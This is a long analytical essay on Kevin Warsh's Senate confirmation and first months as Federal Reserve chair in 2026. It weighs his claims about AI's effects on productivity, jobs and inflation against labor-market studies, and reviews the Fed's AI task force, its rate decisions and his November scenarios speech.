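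Warsh's written answer was no more informative. Warnock asked which half of the mandate concerned Warsh most, what had caused the recent rise in unemployment, and which groups of Americans he worried about. In *Questions for The Honorable Kevin Warsh*, Warsh (2026) replied with two sentences about financial stability, which he called "consistent with the dual mandate", and never mentioned jobs. He had only about a day to answer all the senators' questions, and he answered Warnock's question about struggling workers by repeating a paragraph about the balance sheet word for word. The reply is therefore poor evidence that he didn't care about employment, but it didn't answer Warnock's question. A commentator in The National Memo's *Fed Chair Confirmation Hearing Raises Grave Concerns About Nominee Kevin Warsh* thought Warsh sounded like "a hawk in dove's clothing" who would give employment less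 weight than recent Fed chairs had.

### Moreno's question and the lump of labor

Moreno, who had the last turn, said he worried that some colleagues didn't think AI was real or moving as quickly as it was (2:26:46). "It is happening insanely fast," he said, and asked Warsh whether it could lead to an employment shock, especially in entry-level white-collar jobs.

His worry assumes the productivity gains that Kennedy doubted, because a bank can do without junior analysts only if AI can do their work at a reasonable cost. If those jobs are in danger, Warsh's optimism about output is probably justified. However, employers who believe exaggerated claims about AI may stop hiring before it can do the work, and then the jobs would disappear without the extra output.

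Warsh agreed with Moreno about the pace and said he had changed his own views over the previous six to 12 months as the models improved. He didn't say whether he expected a shock. He was "more confident that there will be improved output" than he was about when the effects would reach the labor market. He said the lag between the two had to be "central to the Fed's thinking".

MeriTalk stressed Warsh's warning that AI's effects on jobs were unclear, while the technology news site FedScoop wrote that he struck a "sunnier tone" than Powell. Nearly a year earlier, Powell had told the same committee to expect "significant changes" to the labor market.

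Warsh was optimistic because he rejected the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any task a machine takes over leaves less for people. In the transcript, he says he believes in the fallacy, but he plainly meant that he thought the idea was wrong. He expected new jobs within two or three years, including some that nobody could yet imagine.

An example shows why economists reject the idea of a fixed amount of work. Suppose 100 accountants prepare 1,000 tax returns, ten each, at $200 per return. AI lets each accountant prepare 20, and competition halves the price to $100.

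| Returns that clients now want | Accountants needed | Clients' total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | $100,000 |
| 1,500 | 75 | $150,000 |
| 2,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| 2,500 | 125 | $250,000 |

If the lower price brings in enough new business, accountants keep their jobs or gain some. If it doesn't, half of them may lose their jobs, but clients who used to spend $200,000 then have $100,000 left to spend on something else, which someone has to produce. Across a whole economy, there is no reason for the total amount of work to shrink permanently.

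The argument is right that the number of jobs isn't fixed, but it doesn't show that new work will appear quickly, pay as well, or suit the accountants who lost the old work. Even a temporary employment shock could hurt. According to FedScoop, Warsh later told a House committee that there would be "more labor" and "more wages" if AI followed earlier trends, but he thought this technology shock was likely to be larger.

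### Why the speed of the transition matters

*Workforce in motion*, a report published in September by the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, as Warsh would expect. But it also estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (the range is six million to 16 million) might have to change to a different kind of job.

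How much unemployment that causes depends on how many people have to move each year and how long each of them spends without work:

extra unemployment ≈ people displaced per year × years each spends out of work

The American labor force is about 170 million people. If 11 million workers were displaced over ten years, that would be 1.1 million a year, compared with about 3.7 million a year if it happened over three.

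| Time in which 11 million people are displaced | Each out of work for six months | Each out of work for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.3% of the labor force | 1.3% |
| Three years | 1.1% | 4.3% |

The number of jobs lost and the number eventually created are the same in all four cases. In the mildest case, economists might struggle to find the effect in the statistics, while in the worst, unemployment rises by about as much as it did in a severe recession. Moreno's remark about speed is therefore a better objection to Warsh than a claim that AI will permanently destroy work, and Warsh had just agreed with him about the speed.

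The longer spells without work are plausible because retraining can take a long time, as it would for a records clerk who wants to become a nurse. Ramírez and colleagues estimated that only one in seven of the displaced workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail, while much of the growth is in health care, construction and management.

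### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence for Moreno's worry comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that used ADP for payroll continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their usual tasks a language model could perform, and compared employment by age across the groups.

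Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose about 10% in the three least exposed groups. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, about 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had kept pace with the least exposed groups. The economists reported this 19% gap in August, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

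The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than dismissing those they had. Employment fell where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they mainly used it for help with tasks. Base pay changed little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided calling this the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

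Rising interest rates are the obvious rival explanation, since the Fed was raising them steeply when ChatGPT appeared. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen concluded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affected overall employment but did not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. That seems fairly strong evidence against the interest-rate explanation, although it doesn't rule out a slow correction after the hiring spree of 2021 and 2022.

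The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (2026) provides a check using government records, which cover far more employers. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of industries, measured state by state, fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release but remained stable in less exposed industries. Unexpected changes in monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

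The rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but this is mostly not good news, because the same rate means fewer hires when a firm has fewer workers. A firm with 100 young workers that hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires about 18, the rate is still about 20%, but two fewer people get a job.

The timing in *You're (not) Hired* is odd because hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT came out, yet hardly any firm could have reorganized its work around a chatbot by early 2023. Perhaps employers held back because of what they expected AI to do, which is the exception to Moreno's logic described above. Or the cause may have been something else that happened at the same time. *You're (not) Hired* mentions remote work and rising education levels, and finds signs that some of the trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

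McKinsey Quarterly reported that economists at the New York Fed blame remote work for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because novices are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found their gap after accounting for remote work. Both findings could be right, since the first concerns unemployment among graduates and the second concerns employment in exposed occupations.

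### Studies that find little effect

Several studies of the whole labor market have found that AI has had little or no effect on jobs. Yale's Budget Lab has found no clear sign of an effect across the economy, according to McKinsey Quarterly, though it considers the growing gap between younger and older graduates consistent with an effect on early careers. LinkedIn's *Building a future of work that works* (2026) attributed sluggish hiring in January more to general economic conditions than to AI, and found no effect on entry-level roles "yet". In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They reported in 2025 that chatbots had changed neither pay nor hours by more than about 1%.

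The Danish result is precise, but the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much. It also covers people who already had jobs. If AI mainly keeps newcomers from getting jobs, a study of existing workers will tend to miss that effect.

The payroll study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in its sample grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%. A large effect on young workers can easily go unnoticed in total employment figures. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their number is 19% lower than it would have been, employment in the occupation is only 1.5% lower.

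The seemingly contradictory evidence mostly fits together. By mid-2026, AI had probably not detectably reduced total employment, but it may well have made it harder to get a first office job. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* reports that Anthropic research published in March also found slower hiring of younger workers into some exposed roles and limited effects on unemployment. Given the lag Warsh expects, stable job statistics in 2026 are little reassurance about 2028.

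### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated a larger shortfall. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb lead RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. About two dozen companies and philanthropies backed its launch in June, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

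*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarized research finding that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote; firms had never hired them.

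The figure depends heavily on the trend. Even if white-collar employment had stayed at its April 2023 level, it would be about 800,000 below the extended trend line. Extending the 2005–2019 trend also assumes that the supply of workers kept growing as before, but Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had said in March that the working-age population had stopped growing. If the correct trend since 2019 were 0.2 percentage points a year lower, the shortfall would be closer to one million.

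Besides AI, the researchers mentioned higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as causes. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had given similar causes for job losses in finance, information and business services. These industries produce more than 40% of American GDP, and their output kept growing as their employment fell, so they already resembled the economy Scott had described.

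The report's evidence on entry-level workers is weaker than its headline suggests. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021, which is a modest drop. A share that is normally 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole, so AI is a plausible cause of the drop.

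Economists at the Canadian bank RBC thought it was too early to say that AI had caused a lasting break. They wrote in *Frozen job ladder* that such a break should come with productivity growth above 3% a year, like the growth that computers and the internet had brought. The latest figure at the time was 0.8%. Growth has since been much faster in one quarter, but was still below 3% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

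### The estimate of 100 million jobs

Nobody at the hearing mentioned a far larger estimate that was circulating in Congress. In October 2025, the Democratic staff of the Senate's labor committee warned in a report released by Senator Bernie Sanders that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff used ChatGPT to estimate from official job descriptions how much of each occupation's work machines could take over, then applied those estimates to the number of people in the occupation. They found that machines could replace 89% of fast-food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers.

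The Senate staff treated a chatbot's ratings of jobs such as truck driving as a forecast. Those ratings are opinions, not measurements, and a different prompt might well produce a different total. Using AI doesn't by itself make the work unsound, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also relied on a language model's ratings of tasks. But they used the ratings to sort occupations into groups, then checked payrolls to see what had happened in each one.

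The estimate also assumes that employers will use machines for whatever work machines could do. A restaurant may keep its counter staff because the machines cost more than the wages, or because customers prefer people. The estimate counts the jobs lost but not the work that lower prices and new products create, which is close to the lump of labor fallacy. A hundred million is more than 60% of all payroll jobs, and about nine times McKinsey's central estimate of the workers who will have to change occupation. The figure is better read as a rough guess at how many jobs AI and other machines might change.

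### What interest rates can do about lost jobs

Scott and Moreno raised their concerns with a future Fed chair, so it matters whether the Fed could address them. The Fed can do a lot when people lose work because customers have stopped spending, the case Bernanke had in mind in the passage Van Hollen read out. Lower rates bring orders back, and firms rehire people for the same work.

Suppose instead that 1,000 office workers lose their jobs because AI does the work. The Fed cuts rates and orders rise, but AI handles most of the extra office work too. The new openings are for nurses, electricians and site managers. If one in seven of the 1,000 can move with little retraining, about 140 find work fairly soon. Employers compete for the few qualified people for the other openings, so pay rises in those trades and pushes up prices. The same cut produces fewer jobs and more inflation than it would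 in an ordinary slump.

Mistaking one case for the other could lead the Fed to a serious error on interest rates. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 5% entirely because skills no longer match jobs. A Fed that still regards 4% as full employment will think output is about 2% below potential, by the usual rule of thumb. The version of the Taylor rule that puts less weight on the output gap would then call for a rate one percentage point lower, even though there is no slack. Lisa Cook's warning about unemployment without slack concerned this kind of error. Warsh would be particularly prone to it because he measures full employment by whether people who want a job can find one.

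Vacancies help distinguish weak demand from a skills mismatch. Unemployment is high in both cases, but vacancies are low in an ordinary slump and high when workers' skills don't match the jobs available. The combination Levanon describes, of jobless graduates and a shortage of blue-collar workers, looks like a mild mismatch. LinkedIn's finding that global hiring was 20% below its pre-pandemic level looks more like weak demand, so the Fed may well face some of both.

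A scenario from Indeed Hiring Lab suggests the mismatch could become severe. If AI replaces tasks without creating enough new ones, unemployment could reach 21.2% in the information industry and 11.8% in finance by 2032, HR Dive reported. This is not a prediction, but Hiring Lab also concluded that the labor market of the next 15 years would need "different people in different places" more than additional people. The Fed cannot set separate interest rates for different occupations or towns.

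Lower rates can still help somewhat in such a transition. People who lose their jobs spend less, so shop assistants and builders lose their jobs too, and the Fed can offset that second round of losses. Employers are also more willing to train beginners when they can't find experienced staff. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argued in November for prioritizing full employment because "tighter job markets give workers options", Irwin and Brown reported. He also wanted to spend some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The Fed has no power to fund those jobs or retraining, so Congress would have to provide most of an answer to Scott and Moreno.

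## What Warsh said and what the Fed did after his confirmation

After the hearing, Elizabeth Warren sent Warsh a sharper version of Blunt Rochester's question in writing. She asked how much more American families would have to pay if the Fed cut rates in the hope that AI would hold prices down, and the productivity boom never came. Warsh gave a single reply to this question and five others on growth, hiring, immigration and tariffs. He wrote that "America's economic potential is accelerating" and promised to assess inflation and the labor market using the best available data.

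At the hearing, Warsh had said that nobody could count on large gains from AI. In writing, he dropped that warning and made the stronger claim that potential output was accelerating, meaning that its growth rate was rising.

Several of Warren's other questions gave Warsh a chance to explain how AI fitted into his views, but he didn't. She asked why he supported rate cuts when core inflation, at 2.8%, was a percentage point above its average during his years as a Fed governor, and he replied that he believed in better data. She also asked whether debt tied to AI threatened financial stability. He answered that question and four others by saying that regulators should monitor the markets.

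Warren also asked Warsh which half of the Fed's mandate he would put first if the two conflicted. He wrote that he did not "generally believe that the Fed's dual mandate works at cross purposes." AI could easily produce such a conflict if the build-out pushes up prices while automation puts people out of work, since the Fed would then have reason both to raise rates and to cut them.

Warnock asked when Warsh would vote for a rate increase. Warsh replied that he did not generally believe in forward guidance, repeating what he had told Van Hollen at the hearing. Warnock also asked whether data had changed any of his economic views in the past year. Warsh had told Moreno that he had revised his views on AI as the models improved, but he gave Warnock no example.

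On 28 April eight Democrats (Warren, Reed and colleagues, 2026), among them Van Hollen and Blunt Rochester, called Warsh's responses to senators' questions "inadequate" and asked for complete ones by 9:30 the next morning, before the committee voted on his nomination. Some vague answers were inevitable, because Warren alone had sent more than 100 questions and Warsh had very little time. Senate Banking Committee Democrats' *Ahead of Committee Vote, Banking Democrats Press Fed Nominee Kevin Warsh* (2026) lists nine complaints, most of them about Trump, Warsh's investments and the 2008 crisis, and none about AI. Warsh won confirmation and took office in late May.

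### The July hearing

Warsh returned to the Banking Committee as Fed chair on 15 July. Asked about the massive investment in AI infrastructure, he said he suspected it would raise measured prices over the next 12 months (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump*). But he distinguished a one-time jump in prices from inflation, and expected "a supply response" to the jump. He said it was up to the Fed whether the jump became inflation.

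He presumably used "supply response" to mean that high prices encourage producers to expand, as memory chip makers were already doing, and that prices then come back down.

Warsh was more candid about timing in this answer than in the one he gave Blunt Rochester in April. He still thought AI would add to supply, but he now accepted that it would raise prices first.

His distinction is sound in theory but hard to apply, because a one-time price increase and the start of lasting inflation look the same at first. If the Fed waits the full 12 months to tell them apart, and raises rates because prices are still rising, the higher rates would take another six to 12 months to affect the economy, by Warsh's estimate. The Fed's response would then take effect 18 to 24 months after prices began to rise.

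When Warsh testified, consumer prices had fallen from May to June for the first time in six years, and annual inflation had dropped from 4.2% to 3.5%. He welcomed the direction but called the figures "imperfect measures of the state of underlying inflation." He had also distrusted the official measures in April, when the inflation news was bad.

Warnock asked what would happen to the economy if none of the big AI companies ever became profitable. Warsh replied that "the capital markets would dry up for them" and that the companies would invest less, according to the transcript in *Warnock Pushes Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh to Implement Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from Senator Warnock's office. When Blunt Rochester asked him in April about gains that fail to arrive, Warsh did not mention that the build-out might stop.

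Warnock asked what a crash would do to people whose retirement savings depend on AI stocks. Warsh said that booms and busts "do not help the real economy" and make the Fed's job harder. He took some comfort from company earnings, which he said had been rising more broadly for several quarters. That would make the stock market less dependent on AI, though it wouldn't protect a saver who owned mostly AI shares.

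Van Hollen's question about a 1% policy rate had been partly about Trump's influence, and he raised that subject again in July. Warsh declined to discuss his conversations with Trump but said he had told him and the Treasury secretary that they had chosen "an independent guy".

### The productivity and jobs task force

After his first FOMC meeting as chair, on 17 June, Warsh announced five task forces to review how the Fed works. They cover communications, the balance sheet, data sources, productivity and jobs, and inflation frameworks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* quotes the productivity and jobs group's instructions to "assess the economic impact of new general-purpose technologies," including AI.

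It has three members. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Asha Sharma runs Microsoft's Xbox business. Charles I. Jones is a Stanford economist who studies growth and was on leave at Anthropic.

Tina Smith questioned these choices at the July hearing, according to FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026). She said that Andreessen had made billions from AI and was a huge donor to Trump, that Sharma had recently overseen thousands of layoffs, and that Jones was doing research for one of the world's most powerful AI companies. She asked whether anyone on the task force had experience in the labor market. She said that people likely to get richer from AI might not seem credible to workers worried about their jobs.

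Warsh called Smith's first question fair and defended all three as among the smartest people he knew. He said Jones had studied how technology shocks affect workers, "both the good and the bad." He said the task force would hear from employers and from people whose jobs AI might change, but would only advise. He and his 18 colleagues on the FOMC, 12 of whom vote at any one time, would decide what to make of its conclusions. He told Smith he did not think the task force's members had a credibility deficit.

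Kennedy had warned Warsh in April about people who talk up AI because they have something to sell. Warsh then chose an investor in AI companies and employees of two AI developers to advise the Fed on AI's economic effects. With the illustrative odds used earlier for Kennedy's warning, one seller's prediction of large productivity gains raises the probability of such gains from 50% to 51%. Three such predictions raise it only to 54%, even if the three people reached their views independently.

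However, that calculation applies to predictions, and the members can offer more than those. AI companies have records of who uses their systems and for what, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics lacks. Other economists can check an analysis of these records, regardless of who paid for it. Anthropic's research in March found slower hiring of young workers into some jobs exposed to AI, a finding that does little to promote its products. Jones may be useful to the Fed partly because of where he was working.

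Warsh told Warnock that the three are "not the deciders", which answers only part of the objection. Although the FOMC can reject a conclusion it finds unconvincing, it can't weigh evidence that nobody collected, and a task force drawn from the industry may not think to look for firms that bought AI and got little from it. Blunt Rochester made a similar point in July when she asked him to include families and businesses that use AI or feel its effects. He gave her his "commitment" to keep the Fed focused on Main Street.

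The task force held a one-day conference on 16 November at the San Francisco Fed, which co-hosted it with the Board of Governors (San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026)). Warsh was scheduled to lead panels for most of the morning with Andreessen, the Stanford economist Nick Bloom and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe (Duprey's *Kevin Warsh Wants to Know If AI Can Transform the Economy* (2026)). Bloom was a good choice if Warsh wanted to hear another view, since he helped run the survey in which more than 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment.

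*Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives at the conference described major productivity gains, while Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's effect on the economy. Regulation may well slow the use of AI in fields such as medicine. But the warning also lets optimists blame regulation if the gains turn out to be small, and the Fed would need some way to tell whether they were right.

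### Rate decisions from June to October

Warsh chaired four rate decisions between June and the end of October, and none was a cut.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Policy rate afterwards | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | No change | 3.5 to 3.75% | Unanimous; inflation was 4.2% in May |
| 29 July | No change | 3.5 to 3.75% | Divided committee; inflation was 3.5% in June |
| 16 September | Increase of a quarter point | 3.75 to 4% | First increase in more than three years |
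| 28 October | No change | 3.75 to 4% | Two members wanted another quarter point |

In June, Warsh got every member to agree on a much shorter policy statement, according to The Business Times' *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review* (2026). Officials left rates unchanged although inflation was stuck well above target, The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026) reported. In July, however, CNA's *Warsh vows not to 'waver' on inflation* (2026) described a divided Fed. Trump had said in April that he would be disappointed without an immediate cut, but he stood by Warsh and called him a "brilliant guy".

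CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* linked the September increase to the ongoing war with Iran. In April, Van Hollen had asked about a cut to 1% or lower by the end of the year. With one meeting left in 2026, the policy rate was almost three percentage points above 1%.

Warsh explained the October decision in the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). He said the economy was growing strongly, business investment was probably rising at a double-digit rate, and unemployment was lower than a year earlier. But inflation had been above target for close to six years, and energy prices had risen again in recent weeks. The committee wanted more information before acting. Warsh said the Fed's job was to make sure that price increases in some sectors "do not broaden out across the economy", the same test he had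 implied in his July answer.

In the same statement, he listed strong productivity growth among the good news and then moved on to inflation. In April, many people had expected him to treat strong productivity growth as a reason to cut interest rates.

Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack dissented because they wanted to raise rates by another quarter point, as Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026) reported. According to Gioino's *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026), a Fed governor and a regional bank president had not dissented together since 1992.

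Hammack had argued that a productivity boom might raise the neutral rate, while Cook had been more open than most of her colleagues to the idea that AI could eventually lower it. They still voted the same way in October, so an official's view of AI's long-run effect on interest rates evidently doesn't determine what they want to do about 4% inflation now.

The September rate increase was smaller than the rise in inflation between June and October, which gives the dissenters some support. In June, the middle of the policy rate's range was about 3.6% and inflation was 3.5%, so the rate after inflation was slightly above zero. By October, the middle of the range was about 3.9% and inflation was about 4%, so the rate after inflation was slightly below zero. Warsh acknowledged that borrowing had become harder for some businesses and households, but said he was "unwilling and unable" to call financial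 conditions tight.

The calculation is less damning if the rise in energy prices proves temporary. People deciding whether to borrow care about inflation over the life of the loan, not over the past year. If they expected inflation of 2.5%, a policy rate of 3.9% would be 1.4% after inflation, which is restrictive by many estimates of the neutral rate.

Warsh also announced that one of the FOMC's eight meetings in 2027, and two in 2028, would discuss long-term strategy without a vote on rates. Such meetings suit a slow-moving question like AI. However, they lengthen the average gap between votes, from six and a half weeks now to about nine in 2028. That is still short compared with the lags in monetary policy, and the Fed can call an extra meeting in an emergency.

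Rugaber reported that after the October inflation figures came out, many FOMC members signaled support for further rate increases, possibly as soon as the December meeting. As of early December, the October decision was the Fed's most recent.

### How far the rate increase counts against Warsh's argument

The September rate increase is strong evidence against the idea that AI would allow the Fed to cut rates in 2026. Anyone who took Warsh's interviews as a forecast of lower rates that year was wrong, and Van Hollen's doubt about the end of the year looks well founded.

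It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will make the economy more productive. Most of the economists polled in February expected AI to change inflation by no more than 0.2 points over two years, but annual inflation fell by 0.7 points between May and June alone. An effect as small as the economists expected could be present in the 2026 figures without anyone being able to detect it.

The version of the Taylor rule used earlier for Van Hollen's question illustrates this. It raises the policy rate by 1.5 points for every extra point of inflation. Suppose AI lowers inflation by 0.2 points while a jump in oil prices raises it by one point. Inflation rises by 0.8 points, so the rule raises the rate by 1.2 points, rather than the 1.5 points it would have without AI. The public would see a rate increase without seeing that AI had made it smaller.

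A real productivity boom might also push rates up, either by raising the neutral rate, as Jefferson had argued, or because AI investment adds to demand before it adds to supply. Rates could therefore rise whether the gains from AI are large, small or nonexistent.

The decisions are also weak evidence of Warsh's own views. Blunt Rochester had asked him how much of his view on interest rates depended on AI's gains arriving quickly. He led the committee when it raised rates before those gains had clearly arrived, which suggests that his "intuition" about AI did not outweigh inflation of around 4%. But he has only one vote, and Fed chairs rarely let themselves be outvoted, so he might have gone along with a majority that wanted an increase even if he privately wanted to wait. In October he did not back the further increase that Cook and Hammack wanted, but he cited a lack of information, not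 AI.

### The November speech and its three scenarios

Warsh's most careful public account of AI as chair was the speech that opened the San Francisco conference, which the Fed published as *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026). He called AI "super intelligence", or SI, throughout the speech because Trump had signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to use that name. Researchers usually reserve the word superintelligence for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything. In the Fed's documents, the term now means AI in general, including the chatbots and coding tools that businesses already use. Warsh is therefore not predicting the system researchers describe when he refers to an "SI-driven expansion".

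Warsh was more cautious than he had been before his nomination. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, observed that he had become more speculative and quoted him calling the conference's aim "a humble one". He had been raising open questions since at least August, when he asked in a Jackson Hole speech published by the Federal Reserve how much of AI's value would go to the owners of scarce assets, such as AI labs and chipmakers, and how much would eventually reach businesses and consumers. His argument about inflation depends on the answer, because AI lowers prices only if companies pass on the savings. ABC News reported that in October he predicted AI would create wealth but said the path might be "very bumpy".

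In San Francisco he said that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside", according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). A year earlier he had written flatly that AI would be a significant disinflationary force, and wanted the Fed to change its forecast to reflect that. He still hoped it would be, but he now agreed with his critics that the statistics did not yet confirm it.

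He also offered a better argument for lasting gains than he had in April. AI might differ from earlier technologies, he said, because it could "supercharge idea generation" and so keep growth well above its long-run average. If AI only makes existing work cheaper, productivity rises to a higher level and then grows at its old pace, whereas faster invention can keep growth itself higher.

Warsh's claim that AI is "structurally disinflationary" holds only if AI permanently raises productivity growth, and it could take a decade or more of productivity statistics to distinguish that from a temporary boost. Suppose one kind of AI raises productivity by 10% over ten years and then adds nothing more, while another permanently raises annual growth from 2% to 3%. After ten years the two economies are almost equally productive. After 30 years, productivity is still 10% higher than it would have been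 without AI in the first economy, and 34% higher in the second.

The Board's staff had begun using simplified models to study how AI might affect the economy, and Warsh described three scenarios, which he stressed were illustrations, not forecasts. *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) summarizes them. Each resembles a doubt that senators had raised in April.

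| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment | Related doubt in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners both gain | Above its long-run average | Close to full employment | Kennedy and Van Hollen, on whether such gains are real or near |
| AI displaces workers | Above its long-run average | Above the full-employment level | Scott and Moreno, on jobs |
| AI disappoints investors | A slowdown, then a recovery without the gains | A more notable rise | Blunt Rochester, on gains that fail to arrive |

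The scenario of broad gains matches what Warsh expected in April, that AI would raise both output and take-home pay. He didn't say how large the gains would be or when they would come, so this doesn't resolve Van Hollen's doubt, which was only about whether enough of them would come within months.

The displacement scenario comes close to Scott's worry that production might rise while employment stayed flat. It also goes further than Warsh did with Moreno, when he wouldn't say whether he expected a shock. Warsh blamed automation and "labor market frictions" for pushing unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. Whether a rate cut would help those workers depends on how far weak demand, rather than mismatched skills, is keeping them out of work. The Fed would have to determine this before using the scenario to set rates.

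In the scenario where AI disappoints, investors lose faith after years of heavy spending, share prices fall and unemployment rises. Warsh had described part of this to Warnock in July, and it was easier to imagine by November, after technology stocks fell sharply at the start of the month. The scenario only partly answers Blunt Rochester's question. The Fed would probably cut rates in such a slowdown, but she had asked about a Fed that had already cut them because it expected gains from AI, and none of the scenarios includes a mistake by the Fed.

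Rugaber noted that Warsh also never mentioned inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centers for some of the recent price increases. Warsh said that AI had "important implications for monetary policy" but did not comment on interest rates. He sorted the possible outcomes only by growth and unemployment, which is odd for a central banker known for arguing that AI would lower inflation.

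Warsh's three scenarios left out a fourth, in which companies keep building data centers, the productivity gains take years to arrive, and the extra demand pushes up prices in the meantime. It is the only one of the four that clearly calls for higher rates in the near term, and it looks much like the economy his colleagues were describing that month. Warsh did say that many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate".
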